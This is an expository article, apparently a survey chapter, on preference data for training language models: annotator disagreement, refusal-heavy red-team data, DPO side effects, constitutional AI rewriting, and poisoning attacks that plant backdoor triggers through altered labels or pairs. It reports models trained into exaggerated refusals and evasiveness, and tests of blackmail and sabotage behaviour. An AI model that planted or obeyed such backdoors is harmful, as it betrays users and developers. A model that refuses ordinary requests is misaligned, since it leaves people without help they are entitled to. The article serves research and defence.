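A developer could ask people to score replies instead of choosing between them. Fitting a model to those scores would recover the average benefit if everyone used the scale in the same way. The psychiatrists did not, even after practising together, and one person's low score may mean the same as another's middling score.

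### Acceptable answers that majority labels erase

People comparing two replies must choose a winner even when they would accept both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three AI replies to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three participants judged the replies to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority. On those prompts, a developer who kept only the most widely accepted reply would discard at least one other that a majority accepted.

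The researchers illustrate the problem with the question of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent. Another is 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Either can be right, depending on what the person means by Malaysia.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of the replies they saw. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two replies with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted a reply with practical advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and described it as balanced and realistic.

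The amount of information lost from the labels depends on how the developer stores them. Suppose 90% of people accept one reply and 80% accept another, independently, and those who accept both or neither choose at random. The first reply wins 55% of comparisons, which gives it a lead of only 0.20 in reward score. If the developer records only the majority verdict, the first reply appears to win every time, and training pushes the two scores as far apart as possible. Keeping individual votes avoids this, as does allowing ties, which helped in the robot experiments. But training can still magnify the small lead. At β = 0.1, if both replies start out equally likely, the policy would give the first one 88% of the time. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so they did not measure how much variety a finished assistant would lose.

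### Three ways to train on disagreement

#### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply. In one version, every reply has an average score μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. A reply that divides people should get a large s. A cautious developer can then rank replies by the low end of their range, which penalises those that some people may strongly dislike.

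They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model's training data combined the two halves without recording which standard an annotator had used. They then tested the reward model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful reply. The last two rows of the table use a version that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores.

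| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per reply | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Compared with using a single score, ranking by the low end of the predicted range roughly halved the error rate on jailbreaks but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. Ranking by the average did worse than a single score, so predicting a range did not help by itself. The researchers tested only the reward models' choices and did not train an assistant on them.

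A range of scores does not fully solve the problem of intensity either. In the pooling example, A's 70% win rate fixes only the ratio inside Φ, the score gap divided by the combined spread, at about 0.52. A gap of 0.52 with a spread of 1 therefore fits the data exactly as well as a gap of 5.2 with a spread of 10. Comparisons with other replies can narrow the possibilities, but they are not always enough to determine how much the minority loses.

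*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each of several ratings. It reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models and argues that a distribution with several peaks can represent disagreement between annotators. Better benchmark accuracy supports that argument only indirectly, because a model can predict the usual choice well without capturing why people differ. The paper also treats a wide distribution as a sign that the model is unsure, so a developer who sees one would still need to find out whether people disagree or the model lacks data.

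#### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group of annotators, then look for a policy that maximises the lowest average reward of any group, minus the usual KL penalty. If the groups are unknown, the method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains that person's choices, refits the models and repeats. During policy training, it finds the group with the lowest reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

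In the experiment with two simulated groups, the model trained with the max-min method beat the original 57.5% of the time by one group's preferences and 60.0% by the other's. The single reward model trained on equal numbers scored 56.0% and 52.0%. This is the fairest comparison, because the max-min method also trained on equal numbers. On two further pairs of groups, the max-min method was ahead by only about 1 to 3 points. With 50 test prompts, differences that small could be due to chance.

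The two groups' wishes may also have been easy to satisfy together. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a short, positive review pleased both. When wishes conflict directly, protecting the worst-off group can deprive everyone else of a large benefit. In the pooling example, the method would choose B, which avoids the minority's loss of 10. But if 99% of people gained 10 from A and 1% lost 1, it would still choose B, giving up an average benefit of 9.89 per person.

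The comparisons also do not determine which group is worst off. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores does not change any predicted choice, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. The developer therefore has to choose a common baseline for the groups' scores. The developer also has to choose the number of groups, and a cluster of careless annotators could end up with the same protection as a real minority.

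#### Giving people different answers

Personalisation avoids some conflicts by letting the answer depend on who is asking. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on Reddit comments and votes, placing the community's name before each question. Their data contained more than a million preference pairs from 187 communities about politics, gender, finance, history and science.

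People and automated judges preferred the replies tailored to a community, and using another community's name made the replies worse. But in a separate test, giving reward models the community's name raised their accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the name was sometimes redundant, because a question can reveal which community it came from. The method also pools each community's votes, so it can still overlook a minority within a community.

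Mistakes about who is asking can be costly. In the pooling example, giving A to everyone who benefits from it and B to everyone else would produce an average gain of 0.7 over always giving B. If the system misidentifies a share e of people in each group, the average becomes

0.7 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 0.7 − 3.7e

Once the system misjudges more than about 19% of people, always giving B is better. Personalisation also requires information that users may not want to give. It can encourage flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a user's profile to a prompt increased inappropriate agreement.

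### Choosing whose preferences count

Better data can improve each of these methods, but it cannot fully determine which one to use. Pooling comparisons favours replies that win often, even if those replies badly harm the people who lose out. Maximising the average benefit allows large gains for some people to outweigh losses for others. The max-min rule gives priority to the worst-off group, however small. Each method reflects a different view of fairness, and a developer who simply averages the labels has adopted one, perhaps without noticing.

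The psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries matters to users because frequent reminders that they are talking to an AI may prevent overreliance but may also drive away someone who has no other support. Jafari and colleagues note that patients, carers and community health workers might set still other standards. They recommend that developers ask experts to state their approach before rating, report how well raters agreed, and use strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review.

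Personalisation can reduce conflicts, but a general-purpose assistant often cannot tell whether a user is curious or in a crisis. Personalisation also cannot settle cases in which a reply affects someone other than the user. If a user wants help that would put another person at risk, the developer has to consider that person's interests, even though they never rated a reply.

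## Harmful replies that annotators cannot easily improve

Suppose a user tells a chat assistant that their marriage has ended and they have not slept for four nights, then asks how many of their sleeping tablets would be too many. The user may want to avoid a dangerous dose, or may be thinking of suicide. The developer samples two replies, one that gives only a number of tablets and another that reads "I can't help with that."

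A better reply might ask directly whether the user is thinking of ending their life, urge them to put the tablets out of reach, explain how to contact a crisis line, and refer the question about doses to a pharmacist. An annotator could see at once that the reply with the number is dangerous but still be unable to write the better one.

Recognising harm, ranking harmful replies and writing a better reply are separate abilities, and a preference pair records only the ranking. Ranking can be hard even when both replies are plainly bad, because a curt refusal may end the conversation with someone who has nobody else to ask. Writing a better reply requires knowing what helps people in a crisis. Most annotators lack this knowledge, and even the psychiatrists in Jafari's study partly disagreed about what helps.

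### Why red-team workers' choices taught refusal

Anthropic ran into this problem while collecting HH-RLHF, the dataset in which Sharma and colleagues later found a preference for agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful reply, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful one. The conversation continued from the chosen reply. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the same procedure. In both projects, the reward model learned to give the more harmful reply the lower score.

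In the tablets example, a red-team worker would pick the reply that gives the number, so the refusal would become the preferred reply in the pair. The conversation would then continue from the number, so both replies in the next turn would follow a harmful one. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore the model's weaknesses thoroughly. They concluded that it showed the model what to avoid, but after the first turn never showed it what a skilled reply to a harmful request looks like.

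Many of the early models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. A model can score very well on red-team prompts by replying "I can't answer that", and to do so it only has to recognise a harmful request. The trained policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were in the middle of the range. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness.

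They called the missing skill "hostage negotiation", in which the model explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. As a partial fix, they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also proposed having workers choose the best available reply in future. An early trial of a similar rule had caused errors because workers sometimes found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while picking the least harmful one. The proposed rule would stop conversations from getting steadily worse, but workers would still have no good reply to choose when both options are bad.

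The instructions given to workers also affected the ranking. For *Constitutional AI*, a second Anthropic paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) told workers comparing finished models to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The model trained on both datasets then had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over the model trained only to be helpful. Its harmlessness rating also fell late in training, and the researchers suspect that the model was becoming more evasive. They had also changed the supplier of workers, so the new instruction may not explain the whole difference.

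### Good replies that the model almost never writes

A preference label records which reply the annotator preferred, not whether that reply is acceptable, so two dangerous replies can get the same label as two excellent ones.

Suppose the starting model writes a good reply to questions like the one about tablets 0.1% of the time. If the developer samples two replies per prompt, the chance that a pair contains at least one good reply is

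1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.2%

so 1,000 prompts yield about two such pairs. There is even a 14% chance that they yield none. In the other 998 or so pairs, annotators can only say which bad reply is less bad.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because PPO and GRPO can reinforce only replies that they sample. Suppose the reward model somehow learns to score the good reply 2 points above all others. With β at 0.1, the exact solution to the training objective multiplies that reply's odds by about 485 million, which would make it almost the only reply the policy gives. But even with 16 samples per prompt, the samples include a good reply for only 1.6% of prompts. On the other prompts, training strengthens the best of the bad replies, which may make the good one even rarer.

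A policy can sometimes reach a good reply in steps. Comparisons between bad replies might teach the reward model to penalize numbers of tablets and to reward concern for the user. The policy could then learn to show concern without giving numbers, which might be better than any reply in the data. This works only if the intermediate replies also score well. A clumsy reply that asks whether the user is safe but also discusses doses may score lower than a flat refusal, and training would then move the policy towards refusing.

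The developer can avoid much of this by making good replies more common before collecting comparisons, though a person or a model must first write good examples for SFT. If training on those examples raised the frequency of good replies from 0.1% to 10%, 1,000 prompts would yield about 190 pairs with at least one good reply. Bai and colleagues describe this as the main purpose of the supervised stage in constitutional AI. That stage changes the replies a model tends to give, so reinforcement learning needs less exploration.

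### How DPO can make both replies less likely

DPO has a further weakness, because its loss depends only on how the two replies' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose the model gives a polite refusal 40% of the time and a blunt one 20% of the time, and an annotator prefers the polite one. Training then lowers the polite refusal to 20% and the blunt one to 1%. The gap that DPO widens has grown from 0 to

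log(20/40) − log(1/20) = −0.69 + 3.00 = 2.30

before multiplying by β, so the loss has fallen. But the two refusals now make up 21% of the model's output instead of 60%. The other 39 percentage points have gone to replies outside the pair, which might include the number of tablets.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen even when a model trains on one prompt with one-word answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs.

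| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | yes |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred word, which is harmless. In the first three rows, where the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

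A language model chooses its next word by comparing its internal state with a vector for each word. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels what the two vectors share, such as their negative meaning, so the training can also make "Yes" more likely.

#### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two replies from the model and labelled a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both replies were refusals or neither was, a reward model picked the preferred one. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

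In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. An annotator who has to choose between two harmful replies produces a pair of non-refusals. DPO on such pairs can make a model less safe even if the annotator always picks the less harmful reply.

To find the pairs responsible, the researchers calculated

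similarity = a·b − a·a

where a is the sum of the model's internal activations over the preferred reply and b is the same sum for the rejected one. Groups of pairs with higher similarity consistently caused larger falls in the preferred reply's probability. Counting the edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict the fall, so a developer cannot rely on how alike the replies look.

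Three changes prevented the loss of refusals:

- The researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, after correcting for length.
- They added an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model for giving the preferred reply a high probability. This raised refusals less than filtering did.
- They trained on replies that a varied set of other models had written and that people had labelled.

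The last result is encouraging for annotators who can recognise a good reply but cannot write one, because sampling from other models may show them one. However, more refusals would not help the user in crisis, who needs a better reply than "I can't help with that". Another drawback is that when both replies are bad, the SFT term trains the model to imitate the less harmful one.

#### Longer training and weaker restraint

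The problem also occurs outside safety data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the preferred and rejected replies both became much less likely after DPO, including in held-out test data, and links this to pairs that are too similar. In one of its examples, both replies are the single word "Female."

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give a mathematical reason for the fall. DPO's loss follows from the usual training objective, but it can also be derived from one whose KL penalty covers only the replies in the dataset. Under this second objective, if some reply outside a pair scores at least as high as both replies in it, the best policy cuts each of the two to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting probability.

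In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on Reddit summaries for four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in every later pass. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, but only 34.7% after four. With a modified loss that strengthens the restraint on a reply as its probability falls, the win rate after four passes was 51.0%. The modified loss therefore prevented the damage but hardly improved on the starting model. The experiment used a very light penalty (β = 0.01), which may have made DPO look worse than it would in ordinary use.

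*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used DPO with an SFT term. The preferred replies stayed close to their starting probability, while the rejected ones became far less likely. The study did not train a model without the term, so it cannot show how much the term helped. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that the lost probability frequently goes to replies that are just as good.

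### Edits and written feedback from people

Ouyang and colleagues questioned in their InstructGPT paper whether comparisons are the most efficient form of feedback. Labellers could instead edit a reply to improve it, or write a critique of it. The paper left open whether a model would learn more from either.

An edit can add a good reply to the training data even if the model would almost never have written it, and SFT can then directly make that reply more likely. But the annotator has to be able to write a good reply. Anthropic's 2022 work gives some indirect evidence of how well people do this. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations between a user and an assistant. Crowdworkers preferred replies from a model trained to be helpful and harmless over the writers' replies 56% of the time.

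This comparison provides little evidence about crises, since the researchers described many of the writers' prompts as "softball questions". The crowdworkers may also have favoured the model because it was trained on crowdworkers' preferences. But the result suggests that hiring good writers is not enough to get replies that annotators rate above a model's.

Edits may also suit some training methods better than others. A small edit produces two replies that differ only where the annotator saw a problem, which should help a reward model learn what the problem was. The same pair may be risky for DPO if the model's internal activations are nearly the same for both replies. SFT on the edited reply alone would avoid that risk.

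Writing feedback on a reply is easier for annotators than fully editing it. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-3-sized models produced 20 revisions of each summary, and the researchers used the revision closest in meaning to the comment for SFT. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time. They preferred those of a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries 44% of the time, but the test used only 100 posts, so the difference is uncertain.

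The comments clearly affected the revisions. The chosen revision included at least one point from the comment 72% of the time, compared with 15% when the model revised without seeing one. In a separate test of removing particular offensive words from a sentence, only the largest models succeeded with any regularity, and they did so less than 40% of the time. Those models are now very old, and newer ones should follow comments far better.

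Scheurer and colleagues did not test harmful advice or compare 100 comments with preference labels that took the same time to collect, so their study does not answer InstructGPT's question. For the user with the tablets, the comment "this is too cold" would probably lead to a warmer refusal. The comment "ask whether they are thinking of suicide" would lead to a much better reply, but the annotator has to know to suggest it.

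### AI rewriting against written principles

Constitutional AI has a model do the rewriting. Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harm. The model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time following one of 16 written principles chosen at random. The researchers used the rewrites and ordinary helpful replies for SFT. In a second stage, an AI used the principles to judge which of two replies was less harmful, and a reward model was trained on these labels and on human labels for helpfulness.

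After the SFT stage alone, the model was less harmful than the purely helpful one but more harmful than one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After reinforcement learning, it was the least harmful of the three according to crowdworkers, and the researchers found that it was almost never evasive. However, the comparison was biased towards the new method, because the human harm labels dated from before Anthropic asked workers to mark down evasion, and the workers who judged the finished models did mark it down. A model trained on human labels collected under the new instructions might have done much better.

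The critiques mattered less than the rewriting. Small models wrote less harmful revisions when they criticised the first answer before revising it, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

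When the researchers trained the model with this method for too long, it became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-team prompts. A user in crisis might find such a phrase kind, but it wouldn't address the danger from the tablets. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction. The replies seemed to improve, but the researchers judged this by reading samples and did not measure it.

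#### Removing the rewriting step

Anthropic's later work on agents measures the effect of rewriting more directly. For the advice dataset, in which users face ethical dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 draft a user's question, improve it, answer it, and rewrite the answer with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution provided. They left out individual steps and trained a model on each version of the data. The table gives the rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing.

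| Training data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No advice data | 22% |
| Advice data without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |
| Advice data without the improvement of questions | 2% |
| Advice data with every step | about 1% |

Without the final rewriting, the advice data hardly helped. The same model wrote the drafts and the rewrites, so it could already produce the better answers, but it seldom did so on the first attempt, even when told to follow the constitution. Developers can therefore use rewriting to get around the sampling problem and obtain good replies from a model that rarely gives them on the first attempt.

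The experiment does not show why the rewriting worked. The final step gave the model both a second attempt and the relevant section of the constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues did not test the effects of these separately. They measured how the trained models behaved as agents. They did not measure whether the advice was good for the people asking, so the result is only indirect evidence about replies to users in crisis.

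### Whether principles replace human skill

AI rewriting means people don't have to write a good reply to each prompt, but they still have to describe what a good reply is like. Under one of the 2022 principles, the model judges which reply a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The model therefore has to know what such a person would say to someone with a box of sleeping tablets. If it doesn't, it may replace a bad reply with a fluent one that is also wrong.

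An expert could write a narrower principle, such as asking about suicidal thoughts before discussing doses. That would pass on knowledge that most annotators lack. It might also produce tactless replies to a carer checking a parent's prescription, so the expert would have to anticipate exceptions to the rule.

A mistake in a principle also spreads further than a poor edit, which affects only one training example. Each of the 16 principles in constitutional AI governed about 46,000 rewrites. However, anyone can read 16 principles and object to one, which makes them easier to check than tens of thousands of preference labels, whose combined effect nobody can work out by reading them. The researchers who chose the principles in 2022 called their selection "fairly ad hoc" and recommended that a wider group redevelop them.

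People also still have to recognise bad replies. Researchers identified the stock phrases as a problem by reading the model's output. Bai and colleagues warn that human feedback stops working once errors are too subtle for people to notice. For example, their model made small mistakes about the history of the word "gaol" that most readers would miss. AI rewriting therefore seems to shift the need for skill to the people who write the principles and check the results. That may still be an improvement, because a developer can more easily afford a few specialists than thousands of hours of specialist editing.

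None of these studies measured how often annotators succeed in rewriting a harmful reply, or compared choices, comments and edits at equal cost. A developer could do both by giving three groups of annotators the same harmful replies and the same amount of paid time. One group would choose between replies, another would comment on them and the third would edit them. Specialists who did not know who wrote each reply could then judge the edits, and the developer could train a model on each group's work. Giving some of the editors extra time would help show whether failed edits came from a lack of knowledge or haste.

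## Preference data altered by hostile annotators

Hostile annotators mislabel data on purpose, unlike those who cannot write a good reply but may still be doing their best. Casper and colleagues were unsure in 2023 whether such attacks were feasible, but later experiments showed that they can work, at least in the laboratory. The share of data that attackers had to alter ranged from 0.3% to 10%, partly because their goals and kinds of access differed between studies.

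### What the attacker controls

An attacker who controls only labels can reverse people's choices but cannot change the prompts or replies. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. They suggest that an attacker could get this access by taking annotation work, paying annotators or infecting their computers.

An attacker who controls whole preference pairs can also write the replies. This is a risk when developers train on public datasets that nobody has checked carefully. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added such pairs to two public datasets. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) altered existing pairs in eight scenarios, and its 2025 edition covers 22 models.

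An ordinary chatbot user controls only prompts and votes, because the model writes the replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm such a user can do. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) gave similar powers to an annotator, who writes a prompt, sees two replies and labels one as better.

Several of these attacks create a backdoor, which means that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger chosen by the attacker.

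| Study | Attacker controls | Data altered | Training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | 0.5% to 10% | Reward model, then PPO | Reward model fails at 0.5%, policy at about 5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Labels | 0.3% to 10% | Reward model, plus RLHF in one language test | Success ranges from about 50% with 10% altered to 100% with 0.3% altered |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole pairs | 1% or 4.6% | SFT, reward model, best-of-32 | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
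| Fu and colleagues, inserting a name | Prompts and whole pairs | 3% | DPO | Use of the name rises by 1 to 82 points, depending on the model |
| Fu and colleagues, lowering quality | Prompts and labels | 5% | DPO | Helpfulness falls by 21 to 58 points |
| Hillel and colleagues, upper bound | Whole training examples | 10% of 2,000 | Mainly KTO | Model picks the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice tests |
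| Hillel and colleagues, user access | Prompts and votes | 10% of 2,000 | Mainly KTO | False claims carry over to new prompts |

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they do not rank the attacks.

### Why a corrupted reward model may leave the policy intact

Rando and Tramèr tried to create a backdoor that would make a model comply with any harmful request containing a trigger. They altered harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF and trained versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On prompts without the trigger, the smaller reward model preferred the safer reply about 74% of the time, regardless of how much data they altered. When they added the trigger, a reward model trained on unaltered data still preferred the safer reply 73% of the time. This fell to 43% when they altered 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons) and to 28% when they altered 5%.

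A complete reversal of the clean model's choices would have given 27%, so the reward model leaned only moderately towards harmful replies at 0.5% but had reversed almost completely at 5%.

Backdooring the policy took more altered data. After PPO, the backdoor appeared in models of both sizes only when the researchers had altered about 5% of the data. PPO can reinforce only the replies that it samples, and the starting model had learned from harmless examples, so it would probably seldom give harmful replies. Suppose it gives one to 2% of triggered prompts, and PPO samples one reply per prompt. With 0.5% of the data altered, PPO samples replies to 212 triggered prompts, and about four of those replies are harmful. With 5% altered, it samples replies to about 2,100 triggered prompts, of which 43 are harmful, and the reward model also rewards each harmful reply more strongly.

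When Rando and Tramèr altered 3% of the data and ran PPO for two passes instead of one, the attack succeeded but was weaker than with one pass at 5%, even though it used more triggered prompts (about 2,550). The reward model's stronger preference at 5% therefore probably mattered as well as the number of triggered prompts. They also suggest that RLHF may tolerate some hostile labels because it must already handle frequent disagreement between honest annotators.

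An attack limited to one harmful topic also succeeded at 3%, but it had little effect on other topics. The results assume the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for PPO. With new prompts, PPO might never encounter the trigger, and the attack would probably be harder.

Reinforcement learning also helped the backdoor work on new prompts and topics. SFT on the altered data did not achieve this, even with 10% of the data altered. PPO raised the amount of altered data the attack needed, but successful attacks worked much more widely.

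#### When the starting model already gives the unwanted reply

Baumgärtner and colleagues needed less altered preference data because they also changed what the starting model wrote. They tried to make an 11-billion-parameter model mention a chosen company, organisation or group in a positive or negative way, without using a trigger. For each prompt, the training procedure sampled 32 replies, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on it. The researchers ran this procedure three times.

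An attack counted as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted became more frequent and appeared in at least 10% of top-ranked replies. Positive attacks put the wanted mention in at least 95% of these replies for all six targets on HH-RLHF and for four of the six on a dataset of Reddit votes. Negative attacks were harder, and in five cases the figure was no more than 3%.

On the Reddit dataset, the attacker added only 1% to the preference pairs, but the added replies amounted to 5.1% of the SFT examples, so the 1% figure understates the attacker's influence. All attacks succeeded when the SFT model already mentioned the target in the way the attacker wanted more than 5.3% of the time. At that rate, a set of 32 samples has about an 82% chance of containing at least one such reply, so the corrupted reward model can usually select one.

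When the researchers instead used a clean reward model to rank the corrupted model's replies, it seldom selected those with the mentions the attacker wanted until they made up a majority of the samples. An attack can therefore fail because the policy rarely writes the reply the attacker wants or because the reward model does not rank it highly.

### Whether DPO lacks this protection

DPO trains directly on the replies in the preference data, so the policy does not need to find the unwanted reply by sampling. If that reply is marked as preferred, the loss falls as the model makes it more likely relative to the rejected one. An attacker who can write replies may therefore be able to teach a DPO model to produce something it would otherwise almost never have written.

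The theory behind DPO supports only part of this argument. DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model start from the same objective, and they reach the same policy given the same altered labels, enough data to cover every reply, and perfect training. If the altered labels give a harmful reply a reward lead of 1 point, and β is 0.1, the exact solution under either method multiplies the reply's odds by about 22,000. A reply that started at 0.1% probability would rise to about 96%.

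The protection that Rando and Tramèr observed therefore comes from PPO stopping short of the exact solution to the RLHF objective, not from the objective itself. A developer who samples more replies or trains for longer may weaken it, and their result with two passes of PPO is consistent with this. With a limited dataset, DPO and a reward model can also generalise differently to replies that are not in the data, so the theory does not establish which method is safer in practice.

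PoisonBench shows that DPO can be very vulnerable, but it does not compare DPO with PPO. In four of the eight scenarios, Fu and colleagues rewrote preferred replies to mention a company, a politician or a political topic. In the other four, they reversed labels to lower helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following. Each attack used a trigger, and without it the models behaved almost normally.

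Altering 3% of the pairs to insert a name raised its use by an average of 0.7 points in Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase grew from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, while the larger Yi model was slightly more resistant than the smaller one. Attacks on helpfulness worked much better than attacks on honesty, which lowered honesty by at most 12 points.

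A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to a similar one. Llama-3-8B used one company's name about 6 points more often with the benchmark's standard trigger, but 97 points more often with a different trigger. Some triggers that were absent from the training data also worked, though often less well, so removing every example of a known trigger might not remove the backdoor.

#### How the effect grows with the amount of altered data

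Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of a name's frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the share of altered data:

log(frequency) = a × share + b

The formula does not support the paper's conclusion that altering even a very small share of the data can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The fitted values of a range from 58 to 183, so altering 0.1% of the data multiplies the name's frequency by only 1.06 to 1.20. The name was rare to begin with, so it would remain rare.

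The frequency grows faster at larger shares, because each additional percentage point multiplies it by between 1.8 and 6.2. The line must become inaccurate at some point, since for one name and model it predicts a frequency of about 190% at a share of 3%.

### Language, simulated robots, games and recommendations

Wu and colleagues tested whether reversed labels alone could promote or demote a chosen output. Except in the RLHF test, they made the task difficult by trying to promote the output that a clean reward model scored lowest or demote the one it scored highest. They measured success by how often the learned reward ranked the target as the attacker wanted. Success declined gradually as attackers knew less of the dataset.

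The language experiment used comparisons of harmful and harmless replies and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Reversing 0.3% of the labels gave a 100% success rate for both promotion and demotion. This result is an extreme case, based on a single run. The dataset contained many similar or identical replies, so an attacker could concentrate a few reversed labels on replies close to the target.

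Wu and colleagues then trained a policy on the corrupted reward model in this setting. The policy chose a randomly selected target reply less than 1% of the time before they reversed any labels, 93% of the time after they reversed 1% of them, and 99% of the time after they reversed 5%. The policy was much less resistant to corrupted labels here than in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, probably because Wu and colleagues promoted one particular reply, whereas a universal backdoor has to work for any harmful request.

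Simulated robots were usually harder to attack. On a one-legged hopping task, promotion succeeded just over 60% of the time with 5% of labels reversed and about 90% with 10%. On a reaching task and a two-legged walking task, it succeeded slightly more than half the time even with 10% reversed. Demoting the best clip was easier. On the hopping task, it worked almost every time with 1% of labels reversed.

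The Atari reward models took images as input, which made them harder to attack. The best promotion attacks approached a 50% success rate with 5% of labels reversed. For product recommendations based on Amazon reviews, the best attack succeeded 60% to 70% of the time with 1% of labels reversed and every time with 5%. Against a simpler, linear reward model, the attack required about twice as many reversed labels to succeed every time.

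Overall accuracy barely changed in most of these tests, so a developer who checked only held-out accuracy would probably miss the attack. Simple methods of choosing which labels to reverse often worked as well as complicated ones, and sometimes better, so an attacker may not need much technical skill or detailed knowledge of the reward model.

The robot and game results cover only the reward model, since the researchers did not train policies on it in those settings. The clips came from random behaviour, and the labels were fixed in advance. Collecting new labels during training, as in Christiano and colleagues' method, would let honest annotators correct a corrupted reward but would also give hostile ones more chances to interfere.

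### Votes from ordinary users

Hillel and colleagues challenge three assumptions that might lead a company that trains on users' votes to expect little danger from any one person. The assumptions are that other users' votes should outweigh a hostile user's, that the user cannot write the model's replies, and that preference training mainly changes style, as many researchers have thought.

They first measured what an attacker could do with more access than a user has. They altered 10% of a dataset of 2,000 training examples, inserting false claims directly as approved replies. The main model had 7 billion parameters, and the main training method was KTO, which learns from separate votes for and against replies. After training, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from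 63.2% to 62.9%.

These two figures show that preference training can change which facts a model states, but they are an upper bound on what users' votes might achieve. An ordinary user cannot insert a reply into the training data, and has to get the model to write the false claim and then vote for it.

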